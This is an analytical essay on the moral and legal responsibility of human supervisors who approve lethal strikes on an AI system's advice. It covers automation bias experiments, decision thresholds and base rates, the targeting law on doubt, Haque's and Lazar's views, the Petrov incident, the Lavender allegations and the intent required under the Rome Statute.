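Stress also affects some tasks more than others. Hou and colleagues describe a simulated cardiac emergency in which paramedics under high stress still completed well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their overall performance, communication and later recall of the case got worse. If the same is true of air-defence crews, stress is a weak excuse for skipping a drilled check, though a better one for failing to make sense of conflicting reports. Whether it excuses Captain Rogers's adviser for not glancing at his console depends partly on how thoroughly the navy had drilled him to do so.

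### Feeling responsible with six choices or one

Automated support can also change how responsible supervisors feel. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people recruited online to oversee an autonomous delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second flight videos. Thirty seconds into each one, an alarm signalled a problem, such as strong wind or a low battery. When the video ended, participants saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

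A simulated AI greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe, leaving participants six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. The correct action was always available in the first nine flights. In the tenth, the drone crashed whatever the participant did. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

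People with one available action felt less responsible than people in each of the other groups. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and understood it less well. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly, so even one alternative seems to have been enough to keep the sense of responsibility.

The group with one action made the best decisions over the first nine flights, as expected, since the only action left was the right one. Reducing the choice from six actions to two brought no significant improvement. In this experiment, the restrictions improved safety only when they removed any meaningful choice. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same participants felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful when they had one action, and that these effects grew over the session. A session lasted about 40 minutes,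 whereas a supervisor may do such work for years.

The group with one action could only accept or reject the AI's proposal, and rejecting it would not save the drone. Across all four groups, participants rejected every action in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions.

Nobody could have prevented the crash on the last flight, so participants with six actions had no more control over it than participants with one, yet they felt more responsible. The appearance of choice was enough to produce this feeling, so a designer could make supervisors feel responsible by leaving a few useless options on the screen. Faas and colleagues call these "pseudo-choices" and argue that oversight based on them should not satisfy regulators.

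A supervisor's sense of responsibility is therefore poor evidence of actual responsibility. The experiment's main question also did not separate moral responsibility from merely having caused the crash. The experiment involved novices and a simulated drone, and nobody died, so trained supervisors might feel differently after a killing.

### Whom observers hold responsible

Relatives, journalists and jurors judge the supervisor from outside. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, asked 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany to rate the moral responsibility of a pilot and a general for a war crime, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the story, the general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and others that it was an AI "fully capable of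 taking its own decisions".

Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI. They held the human pilot more responsible than the AI, but on average still rated the AI's responsibility above the midpoint of the scale. They held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human, though less responsible than the human pilot. The average rating for pilot and general together barely differed between the two versions, and the pattern was similar in all three countries.

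Many philosophers think that such a case could leave a responsibility gap, in which nobody is a fitting target of blame. Kneer and Christen found, however, that ordinary people assign part of the responsibility to a machine, which cannot explain itself to the families or make amends. Kneer and Christen warn that people with dubious motives could exploit this by shifting blame from themselves to the machine.

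The researcher Madeleine Elish argued in 2019 that the human nearest to an automated system tends to absorb the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over it. She called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology instead of the person.

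Kneer and Christen's results only partly support Elish's claim. People held the general more responsible when an AI replaced the human pilot, as she would expect. But they also assigned a substantial share of the responsibility to the AI, and they judged the general less harshly than they would have judged a human pilot. Kneer and Christen also cite experiments from 2022 in which superiors escaped punishment more easily when they had delegated a task to a machine rather than a person.

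The general is also an imperfect stand-in for the person Elish has in mind, because he decided to send the aircraft and nobody in the story was watching a screen with a few seconds to intervene. A better test would keep a supervisor's control the same and vary only whether the bad advice came from a machine or a colleague. Mock-jury studies of radiologists come closer to this.

The way a report describes an AI may also affect whom people hold responsible. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) summarises an experiment by Petersen and Almor, who described a harmful AI either as an agent ("Dr. AI advised") or as a tool that people had used. The wording changed how participants assigned responsibility, especially among those with little experience of such systems. Lo Bue and colleagues suggest that describing an AI as an agent can shift responsibility from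 developers and organisations to both the user and the system. That would support Elish, since the user is often the nearest human.

Elish's claim also concerns official inquiries, which may judge differently from survey participants. Admiral Crowe's decision to clear the crew of the *Vincennes* cannot refute a claim about a tendency, but it shows that an institution may protect the nearest human when blaming that person would also embarrass the institution. The experiments support the claim that people scrutinize a nearby human more when a machine has done the killing, but they do not establish that this person usually receives most of the blame.

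### If most trained people would have erred

A supervisor's lawyer could use the evidence on automation bias to argue as follows:

1. A supervisor is to blame for a mistake only if they did worse than others could reasonably expect.
2. Nobody can reasonably expect a supervisor to do better than most well-trained people would have done in the same conditions.
3. Most well-trained people would have made this mistake.
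4. The supervisor is therefore not to blame.

The second premise is too strong. If most of a unit skips a tedious check, each member could still have done it. The fact that an error is common excuses someone only if it shows that people who were trying to avoid it could not reliably do so. Investigators therefore need to know how trained people perform when they make an effort, as well as what the supervisor's colleagues usually did.

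The third premise depends on whether the supervisor could check the advice. Most of Holbrook's participants deferred to a robot when the evidence had disappeared. But the cadets, when they could still see the evidence, followed wrong advice only about 8 per cent of the time. So a supervisor who approved a strike despite a clear contradiction on the screen cannot use the cadets' results to claim that most trained people would have done the same.

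The supervisor may not need the argument if no contrary evidence was available. In that case, the approval was right on the evidence if the system had a good record and the stakes justified acting on its advice. The argument is most useful when contrary evidence was available but hard to take in, as it was for a crew hearing false reports while its ship was in a gunfight. The surveyed cadets were not in that position, so their answers cannot establish what a reasonable sailor would have noticed.

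Even a low error rate makes a mistake likely over a long career. Suppose a supervisor has an 8 per cent chance of following any given wrong recommendation, and each decision is independent. After 20 wrong recommendations, the chance of having followed at least one is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81 per cent. At that error rate, most supervisors would eventually make such a mistake, even though most would avoid it on any particular occasion.

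This does not excuse the mistake the way inability would, because the supervisor had the skill to catch it. But it makes a single lapse weak evidence of carelessness or unfitness for the job. It also means whoever assigned the work could have predicted that some wrong recommendations would get through.

### Whose duty it is to guard against a known bias

One reply to the lawyer is that people who know about a bias have a duty to guard against it. A driver who knows that a medicine makes them drowsy should stay off the road, and cannot excuse a crash by pointing out that the medicine makes most people drowsy. In the same way, a supervisor who knows about automation bias should take precautions before the shift starts, and may be to blame for a bad approval because they failed to do so.

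The comparison is only partly fair, because the driver can decide not to drive, whereas a supervisor usually cannot redesign the console or refuse the shift. Knowing about the risk may not help much. Holbrook's robot told participants that it was fallible, and most of them deferred to it anyway. The effects can also outlast the advice. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers removed it.

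Supervisors can still, on their own, learn the system's error rate, look at the image before the label if the software allows it, and say so when they have had no time to check. These are reasonable demands, and a supervisor who ignores them may be negligent.

The command controls the more powerful precautions because it decides what appears on the screen first, how many targets each person reviews and what the training covers. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a recommendation, or showing it only when they ask for it. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, but the participants were planning healthy meals, so commands should test the measures with their own crews before relying on them.

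Organisations can also lead staff to trust automation too much. In 2003, failures involving the Patriot missile system's automated identification of aircraft contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings helped cause the accidents. Kahn and colleagues add that if an organisation tells staff in its standing procedures to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from decisions higher up, not from an operator's bias.

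*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* argues that it is unfair to put the full burden on a user or commander, because individuals cannot reliably judge and correct autonomous weapons at the speed of combat. *Tools of war and virtue*, in a related argument about moral skill, says that a single operator may not see enough of a campaign to notice that its growing scale has changed what is permissible, so the institution has to watch for this. A political declaration endorsed by nearly 60 countries as of October 2024 urges states to train those who use or approve military AI, partly to reduce automation bias.

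The supervisor has a duty as well as the command. If the software shows raw data before the label and the supervisor chats instead of looking, the supervisor is to blame for any error that looking would have caught. If the label appears first and there is no time for an independent look, a supervisor who follows it as most trained people would has a good excuse. The officials who approved that layout do not have this excuse, because they had months to read the research and test the screen.

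## How sure a supervisor must be before acting

A supervisor who has no time to check the basis for an AI system's label may still be right to act on it if the label is reliable enough for the stakes. An air-defence officer might mistakenly fire on an airliner or fail to fire on a missile, and how sure the officer must be before firing depends on how bad each mistake would be.

### The decision threshold

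Let p be the probability, on the officer's evidence, that the track is a missile. Let W be the harm of acting wrongly, which here means destroying an airliner. Let M be the harm of wrongly holding back, which here means the deaths that an interceptor would have prevented. Firing does harm only if the track is not a missile, so its expected harm is (1 − p) × W. Holding fire does harm only if the track is a missile, so its expected harm is p × M. Firing is less harmful on average when (1 − p) × W is smaller than p × M, which rearranges to:

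p > W / (W + M)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It is 50 per cent if acting wrongly and wrongly holding back are equally bad, and 90 per cent if acting wrongly is nine times as bad.

Suppose the officer serves on a warship, every track that is not a missile is an airliner with 290 people aboard, and a missile that got through would kill 150 of the crew on average. If the interceptor always hits, the threshold is 290 / (290 + 150), or about 66 per cent. If it stopped only 70 per cent of missiles, firing on a real one would save 105 lives on average instead of 150, and the threshold would rise to about 73 per cent.

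### From an alarm to a probability

Suppose that 2 per cent of tracks like this one are missiles and the rest are airliners, and that the system detects 95 per cent of the missiles and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the airliners. Out of 10,000 such tracks, 200 are missiles, and the system flags 190 of them. It also flags 294 of the 9,800 airliners. So 190 of the 484 flagged tracks, or about 39 per cent, are missiles. That is well below 66 per cent, so the officer should hold fire.

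The system classifies 97 per cent of all tracks correctly, but missiles are so rare that the airliners it mistakes for missiles outnumber the missiles it correctly identifies. The proportion of missiles among all such tracks, here 2 per cent, is called the *base rate*. If an enemy offensive raised it to 20 per cent, the same alarm would mean a missile about 89 per cent of the time, and the officer should fire. Someone who knows the system's error rates but has no idea of the base rate does not know how much to trust an alarm.

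Suppose a separate receiver picks up a radio signal that a missile is five times as likely to emit as an airliner. The alarm alone gave odds of 190 to 294 that the object was a missile. Multiplying by five gives 950 to 294, a probability of about 76 per cent, so the officer should fire.

The multiplication is valid only if the signal is independent of the alarm, meaning that an airliner that has fooled the system is no more likely than any other airliner to produce the signal. If the system had already used the signal to classify the track, the officer would be counting the same evidence twice. Two sailors who read the same faulty display also supply only one piece of evidence, however confidently they agree.

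So far, each death has counted equally, but many people think that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to prevent a death. If the officer counts each wrongful killing double, W becomes 580 and the threshold rises to about 79 per cent. The officer should then hold fire on evidence that justified firing when each death counted equally. The formula does not settle which weighting is correct, but it shows when the choice affects the decision. With the alarm alone, the officer should hold fire under either weighting.

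### What a wait costs and gains

An officer who is 76 per cent sure that a track is a missile might have time for one more radio call. Suppose half of all airliners would answer it and no missile would. About 24 per cent of such tracks are airliners, so the call would reveal an airliner about 12 per cent of the time and spare 290 people, an average gain of about 34 lives. But the delay lets a real missile come closer, which may make it harder to hit. For each percentage point the delay takes off the chance of interception, a little over one more life is lost on average, so the call is worth making unless it lowers that chance by more than about 30 points.

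If only one airliner in ten would recognise that the call was meant for it, the gain shrinks to about 7 lives and the officer can accept losing only 6 points. The *Vincennes* was in a similar position, since its warnings did not make clear which aircraft they addressed. Better radio call procedures therefore change what an officer ought to do, as well as what the officer can find out.

An unanswered call also raises the probability of a missile, from 76 to about 87 per cent if half of airliners would have answered, but only to about 78 per cent if one in ten would have. The table shows the officer's position at each stage, assuming that the call does not reduce the chance of interception.

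| Evidence and weighting | Probability of a missile | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm alone | 39% | 66% | Hold fire |
| Alarm and independent signal | 76% | 66% | Fire |
| The same, with wrongful killings counted double | 76% | 79% | Hold fire |
| The same, after an unanswered call that half of airliners would answer | 87% | 79% | Fire |

An officer whose evidence is still below the threshold for firing loses nothing by using the remaining time to check, because they would have to hold fire anyway. Delay becomes a disadvantage only once the evidence is strong enough to justify firing.

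### Why a confidence score may mislead

Many systems display a score such as "97 per cent" beside a label. A supervisor can use that score as p only if the system is *calibrated*, meaning that about 97 per cent of the tracks it scores at 97 per cent are missiles.

A score can fail this test even when the software has no fault. Suppose the developers tested the system on tracks of which half were missiles. With the error rates given above, an alarm in those trials would be right 95 times out of 98, or about 97 per cent of the time. If the screen shows that figure at sea, where 2 per cent of tracks are missiles, the officer will believe that the track is 97 per cent likely to be a missile when the true probability is 39 per cent, and will fire when holding fire is clearly better. Other scores are not probabilities. A number from 1 to 100 may only rank people or objects by how closely they resemble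 past targets, in which case 80 means only "more suspicious than 70".

A command can correct a misleading score if it learns what the labelled objects turned out to be, but in war it often doesn't find out. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated more than 100 air strikes by the American-led coalition in northern Iraq. As Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities* recounts, they found that one strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. A command that recorded those strikes as successes and used the records to check its software would greatly overestimate the software's reliability.

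### The law on doubt and verification

The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions and binds 174 states, though not the United States. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. Article 50 requires them to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools.

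Articles 50 and 52 concern how strong the evidence must be, and article 57 concerns how hard an attacker must look for it. A strike in Mosul in September 2015 shows why both matter. Coalition aircraft destroyed two homes belonging to the Razzo family and killed four people. According to Just Security, the coalition had watched the homes by drone for 95 minutes over three days and seen unarmed men opening a gate for vehicles. In its report, the coalition interpreted this as a sign of "access control" at an enemy headquarters, and explained that no weapons were visible because fighters at such sites often hide them.

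But families open gates too, and evidence that is equally likely from a home or a headquarters should not change the probability, however much of it the analysts collect. The article argues that the duty to verify is a duty to look for evidence *inconsistent* with civilian use. Nothing in the published report suggested that the coalition was short of time or drones, so further surveillance seems to have been feasible.

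The duty to verify may also cover the software. Natali Gbele argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) that commanders who rely on AI to process intelligence must verify the reliability of the system as well as the nature of the target. This modestly extends their existing duty to assess the reliability of what intelligence services tell them. A supervisor with 40 seconds to act can meet it only by preparing beforehand, such as by learning the base rate and what the score means. The command is responsible for testing the system.

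States disagree about how much doubt rules out an attack. The Netherlands gives a person the benefit of "any uncertainty", and Spain has a similar standard. Taken literally, the Dutch standard would almost never allow the officer to fire, since a track that is 99 per cent likely to be hostile could still be an airliner. France and the United Kingdom hold that only "substantial doubt" counts, and that the rule on doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the permissible amount of doubt varies with what is at stake, which is close to the threshold formula in words.

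Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, write that approach as an inequality. They suggest that an attack on a doubtful target is lawful when the value of its intended effect (M), multiplied by the probability of achieving it, exceeds the value of the unintended harm (W), multiplied by the probability of causing it. They break the first probability into the chance that the identification is right (p), the chance that the weapon destroys the target, and the strength of the link between destroying it and the military result. If the weapon is equally certain to work whether or not the identification is right, and destroying the right target is certain to produce the military result, their inequality reduces to p > W / (W + M). If killing an insurgent leader would achieve little because a deputy would take over, M is smaller and the attacker must be surer of the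 leader's identity.

In their version, M is a military advantage, which may not save lives. They concede that nobody can calculate such values precisely and warn against applying the formula mechanically. This is a bigger problem for target approval than for air defence, where both mistakes kill people and the supervisor can at least count them in the same units.

### The American manual and its later history

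The US Department of Defense's 2015 *Law of War Manual* denied that any legal presumption of civilian status existed. It required only a good-faith decision based on the available information and did not mention the duty to verify. In a critique on Articles of War, a West Point blog, Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts quote one reason for rejecting the presumption, which is that enemies might exploit it by hiding among civilians.

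The US Department of Defense reversed its position in July 2023. Michael Schmitt's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023) explains that the manual now tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Commanders may still attack despite "some doubt" if they act in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target. What counts as reasonable may depend on the time available, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. These are roughly the quantities the officer needs (W, M and the harm from waiting), but the manual sets no figure for any of them. In announcing the change, the department stressed that commanders could still decide "at the speed of relevance".

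Since then, the institutions that apply the manual have changed more than the presumption has. Human Rights Watch (2026) accuses Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth of deliberately weakening protections for civilians by replacing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolishing teams that worked to limit civilian harm. If so, fewer people are in a position to tell a commander that the evidence is too weak, and the rule depends heavily on such people because it leaves so much to judgement.

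American forces have also worked under stricter standards set by policy, not law. In Iraq and Afghanistan, rules of engagement required "positive identification", defined as a "reasonable certainty" that the target was a legitimate military target. For counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, the Obama administration required in 2013 "near certainty" both that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. In 2017 the first Trump administration reportedly lowered the standard for the target's presence to reasonable certainty but kept near certainty for avoiding civilian harm, as Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* describes. Human Rights Watch (2017) warned that the change made unlawful civilian deaths more likely. Its field research during the Obama years had also found that American forces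 did not always appear to follow the civilian harm standard.

The threshold formula shows how much such a change in wording could matter. If near certainty meant 95 per cent and reasonable certainty meant 80 per cent, the formula would imply that a mistaken strike is 19 times as bad as a missed opportunity under the first standard, but only four times as bad under the second. A high standard is easier to defend away from a battlefield, because the target often poses no immediate threat and the attacker can usually wait. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported that the second Trump administration again loosened the limits on such strikes in 2025 and broadened the range of people commanders could target.

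### Haque's minimum

In *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012), the legal scholar Adil Haque objects that if soldiers only had to weigh harms against each other, they would sometimes be allowed to intentionally kill people who are probably, or even almost certainly, civilians.

If the missile would kill 1,000 people instead of 150, the threshold falls to 290 / 1,290, or about 22 per cent. The formula then implies that the officer should fire on the alarm alone, even though the track is more likely to be an airliner than a missile.

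Under Haque's alternative, attackers must at least reasonably believe that the target is military. Schmitt and Schauss explain that on his account the evidence for this must clearly outweigh the evidence against it, and must be reliable enough to justify forming a belief at all. Above that minimum, attackers need more certainty as the harm from a mistaken attack grows relative to the harm from holding back. The required certainty rises steeply, because Haque holds that killing an innocent person is morally worse than letting one die. A soldier needs the highest degree of confidence before shooting three armed men who threaten nobody at the moment, somewhat less if they seem about to attack a similar number of people, and only the minimum if they seem about to attack many more.

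In the original example, when the supervisor has only the alarm, Haque's view gives the same answer as the formula, because a 39 per cent probability cannot support a reasonable belief that the track is a missile. With the signal added, the evidence probably meets his minimum, and the decision depends on how much worse killing is than letting die. Counting wrongful killings double is one crude way to represent that difference.

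*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) questions both parts of this account. It would replace the soldier's reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the target is more likely than not to be a combatant. It then argues that once the evidence meets that standard, giving extra weight to killing counts the same consideration twice. Even if it does not, the paper argues, the extra weight should be small because soldiers have special duties to protect one another. A naval officer does owe something to the crew, but the passengers never agreed to bear risks for the crew's sake, and it is hard to see why the officer's loyalty should make the passengers' deaths count for less.

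Any fixed minimum level of certainty is harder to defend in the version with 1,000 lives at risk. If the officer has only the alarm to go on, holding fire would lead to about 393 deaths on average and firing to about 176. On Haque's view, the officer must still hold fire, even though that means over 200 more deaths on average. His supporters can say that nobody may deliberately destroy what is probably an airliner to protect others from what is probably not a missile. Those who find that too rigid have to explain why comparing expected deaths would not also let a soldier shoot a man who is probably a farmer, on the small chance that he is about to bomb a crowd.

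The law is closer to Haque's position, because someone who is probably a civilian is surely a case of doubt under article 50. Schmitt opposes any single fixed threshold, but he recalls in Articles of War that in 2016 he and two colleagues urged the Pentagon to recognise a presumption of civilian status when the preponderance of the evidence supports it.

### Lazar's sliding scale

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2018), in *In dubious battle*, rejects fixed thresholds of certainty for killing, such as the proof beyond reasonable doubt that criminal punishment requires. He concludes that this approach faces insurmountable obstacles, and prefers to adapt decision theory, which weighs each possible outcome by its probability, to an ethics that takes rights seriously.

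Lazar argues in *Duty and Doubt* that special thresholds such as 50 per cent are suspect because the verdict can depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose a track has a 30 per cent chance of being a missile, a 30 per cent chance of being an armed drone and a 40 per cent chance of being an airliner. Neither hostile identity reaches 50 per cent alone, but together they make it 60 per cent likely that the track is hostile. Haque has a good reply in this case, because the division that matters is the legal one between military and civilian. Lazar's other argument is harder to answer. He thinks that if crossing a threshold matters morally, there must be a moral reason why, and that reason belongs in the value given to the outcome, not in a special rule about probabilities.

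In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) imagines a demolition worker, Allie, who blows up a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, she had good evidence that the building was empty, and the chance that someone was inside was 1 per cent. In the other, she had heard a voice, and the chance was 80 per cent. Most philosophers would say that Allie is more to blame in the second version but that the killing is equally bad in both. Lazar argues that the killing is also worse in the second version, because it shows more disrespect for Bruce and makes his survival depend more on luck.

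His reasoning about disrespect also applies to the officer. By demolishing the building at 80 per cent, Allie treats Bruce's life as worth no more than 1.25 times the profit from the demolition. An officer who fired on the alarm alone, at 39 per cent, would be treating the lives of 290 passengers as worth no more than those of 97 sailors. The officer might feel only dread and goodwill towards the passengers, but would still be giving their lives too little weight.

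On this view W is not fixed, because killing people who were probably innocent is worse than killing people who were probably not. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the weight of the wrong rises linearly with the probability of innocence, from its ordinary level near zero to double that near one. The officer's threshold then rises from 66 to about 71 per cent. An officer who is 76 per cent sure may therefore fire, whereas doubling the weight at every probability would forbid it. For an officer who is only 39 per cent sure, the wrong has about 1.6 times its ordinary weight.

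Lazar's account fits the officer better than a rigid minimum because it can respond to very large differences in what is at stake. For target approval, Haque's minimum is the safer rule. A command that wants to strike can always describe a target as extremely valuable, and under a pure sliding scale each exaggeration of M lowers the certainty it needs. A fixed minimum protects people against such exaggeration, and it has little downside when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow.

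### Can anyone use a threshold in seconds?

An obvious objection is that nobody can estimate a base rate, multiply odds and weigh lives in 40 seconds. Schmitt and Schauss add that soldiers seldom treat uncertainty as a fixed quantity to compare with a threshold. They judge the situation as a whole, and experienced commanders do much of this intuitively.

Lazar replies that such a theory is a standard for judging which options were permissible given the information at the time, not instructions to follow in the moment. Investigators can apply it even if the officer could not, as long as they use the probabilities that the officer's evidence supported and ignore anything learned later. The standard of proof for showing that the officer fell short is a separate question for a court.

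This leaves the officer without guidance, but the command can do the arithmetic in advance and might give the crew a rule such as "hold fire on an alarm alone; fire on an alarm with an independent signal". If all deaths count equally, that rule is correct when between about 1.2 and 5.8 per cent of such tracks are missiles. The staff therefore don't need to know that the base rate is exactly 2 per cent, only that it lies in that range. They can issue a different rule when the war changes.

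Such a rule must still allow for evidence that its writers did not foresee, such as a pilot's voice on the distress channel. It also moves part of the responsibility for a mistaken launch to whoever chose the numbers. If the staff assumed a base rate of 10 per cent without looking at any records, an officer who followed their rule faithfully might kill 290 people without being at fault. And if the command punishes one kind of mistake much more than the other, officers may apply their own threshold without saying so.

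### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when the country's new warning satellites reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and soon afterwards four more. Petrov had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for launches.

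Petrov had evidence against the alarm. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also knew the system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches, which was weak evidence at first because missiles would take some minutes to come into its view, but grew stronger as time passed. Even so, he later described his judgement as at best a 50-50 guess.

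Petrov was right to hold back even if he was 50 per cent sure that the attack was real. A false report could have contributed to a nuclear war. Failing to report a real attack would have left the Soviet leadership less time to retaliate, but retaliation would not have stopped the incoming missiles. If a false report was only three times as bad as a failure to report a real attack, Petrov needed to be 75 per cent sure before reporting one, and a false report was surely much worse than that.

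Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have spotted the error, so the expected harm of a false report was the harm of a war multiplied by the chance that they would believe him. But the same reasoning applies to failing to report a real attack, since a true report would also have mattered only if his superiors believed it. A government that relies on the threat of retaliation to prevent an attack may also want its officers to report every warning. That is a reason to pass on the data with an honest statement of doubt, but not to confirm an attack when the odds that it is real are only even.

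People admire Petrov partly because no missiles arrived. On the reasoning above, his decision would have been just as good if they had.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described an AI system called Lavender that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants and had marked as many as 37,000. According to these sources, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a marked person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The military allegedly approved this after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding that the system was right about 90 per cent of the time.

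The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It said that Lavender is a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, not a list of confirmed targets, and that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. If that is accurate, the 20-second reviews were not the main check, and the probability that an approved target was a militant may have been well above 90 per cent. The officers and the military gave conflicting accounts of how people used the system, so any judgement of the supervisors depends on which account is accurate.

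The 10 per cent error rate in the officers' account is not enough by itself to condemn the practice. If p is 90 per cent and every death counts equally, the formula permits a strike when killing nine real militants would prevent more than one death, which could be true in a war. Haque's minimum might also be met, although 90 per cent accuracy in a sample does not guarantee that the evidence about any particular man was any good.

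The calculation changes once it includes other people in the building. The same sources said that strikes often hit people at home, and that for junior militants the military accepted as many as 15 or 20 civilian deaths. Suppose a strike would kill five relatives and neighbours. They die whether or not the identification is right, so each strike on a real militant would have to prevent more than five deaths to reduce the total. A reviewer who checks only whether the man is a militant leaves out the larger part of the harm. Harm to bystanders falls under a separate legal test, proportionality, which compares expected civilian harm with military advantage.

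The short review is also hard to reconcile with article 57. Confirming that a target is male helps only if the system often flags women by mistake. A twenty-second check of the target's sex would not have caught errors the investigation described, such as flagging civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants, or men who shared a militant's name or had acquired his old phone.

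A longer check could have saved many lives. If an hour's work exposed half of the mistaken identifications, it would prevent one strike in 20 and, with six people in each home, spare about three lives for every ten targets reviewed. Some targets might leave home during that hour, which would be a real military loss. But by the officers' account, most of these men were not about to attack anyone, so the reviewers were not in Petrov's position or the air-defence officer's. If commanders set a pace that allowed only 20 seconds, they chose to accept mistakes that an available check could have prevented.

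## What a criminal court must prove about a supervisor

A court cannot convict a reviewer just for approving a strike after 20 seconds on evidence too weak for the stakes. The prosecutor must also prove what the reviewer knew or intended.

### Sure enough to fire, sure enough to convict

A criminal court can convict a supervisor only if it has no reasonable doubt that the supervisor committed an offence. A supervisor who acted despite a reasonable doubt about whether the target was genuine isn't necessarily guilty. For example, an air-defence officer who is 76 per cent sure that a track is a missile has a reasonable doubt about it, but may still be right to fire because waiting could also kill people.

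Conversely, a court could mistake proof that the evidence did not justify a launch for proof that the officer knew this. Suppose the officer fired on the alarm alone, and experts prove beyond any doubt that such an alarm means a missile only 39 per cent of the time. If the screen displayed "97 per cent" and the officer believed it, the experts have not proved that the officer knew the track was probably an airliner.

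Courts and other bodies use several standards of proof:

| Standard | Rough meaning | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to believe | The evidence supports the conclusion, though other explanations remain possible | Arrest warrants; many UN fact-finding inquiries |
| Balance of probabilities | More likely than not | Claims for compensation; many disciplinary hearings |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable explanation consistent with innocence remains | Criminal convictions |

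The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals under the Rome Statute, requires stronger proof as a case proceeds. Its judges issue an arrest warrant if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed a crime, send the case to trial if there are "substantial grounds" to believe it, and convict only if guilt is proved beyond reasonable doubt. So if a UN inquiry finds reasonable grounds to believe that a strike such as the one on Minab was unlawful, it has not shown that any individual is guilty.

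Suppose a log shows that a supervisor approved the strike on the bakery van after two seconds, although the shop's name was visible in the picture. That is a good reason to open an investigation, and a disciplinary panel could find it more likely than not that the supervisor never looked properly. But on a charge of deliberately attacking a civilian, the prosecutor must prove that the supervisor realised whose van it was. Two seconds of viewing suggests that the supervisor did not, so the same log that supports a finding of carelessness can weaken the more serious charge.

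### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

A strike can break the law of war without being a war crime. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that failing to take feasible steps to verify a target is itself a violation, but that a war crime also requires a guilty state of mind. The state of mind required depends on the law the court applies.

The Rome Statute is especially demanding. *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) explains that article 30 normally requires both intent and knowledge for a conviction. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". They know of a circumstance if they are aware that it exists. For the crime of attacking civilians, the accused must also have intended civilians to be the object of the attack.

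Coco imagines a drone that mistakes a civilian car for an enemy military vehicle and asks its operator for permission to fire. The operator agrees. Because the operator meant to attack the car but did not know it was civilian, a prosecution would probably fail.

Another crime under the Rome Statute covers attacks that the accused knows will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. The rules that accompany the statute require the accused to have actually judged the harm clearly excessive. An operator who trusted the system's estimate and never considered whether the harm was excessive has not made that judgement.

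Many legal systems recognise a weaker form of intent called *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees that harm may result and accepts the risk. ICC judges held in 2009 that article 30 excludes it, because the accused must have seen the consequence as almost certain. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reports that the court reaffirmed this reading in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader.

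Additional Protocol I uses a different word, making it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully" and cause death or serious injury. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said that "wilfully" covers recklessness but not mere negligence. It adopted a definition from the ICRC's commentary on the protocol, under which a reckless person is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening".

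The judges then wrote that the accused must have been aware, or "should have been aware", that the victims were civilians, although "should have been aware" normally describes negligence, which they had just excluded. The tribunal's own summary, the ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), omits those words. The appeal judges in the later Strugar case, as quoted by the Case Matrix Network, also said that negligence is not enough. It is therefore safer to read the judgment as requiring that the accused at least realised the victims might be civilians.

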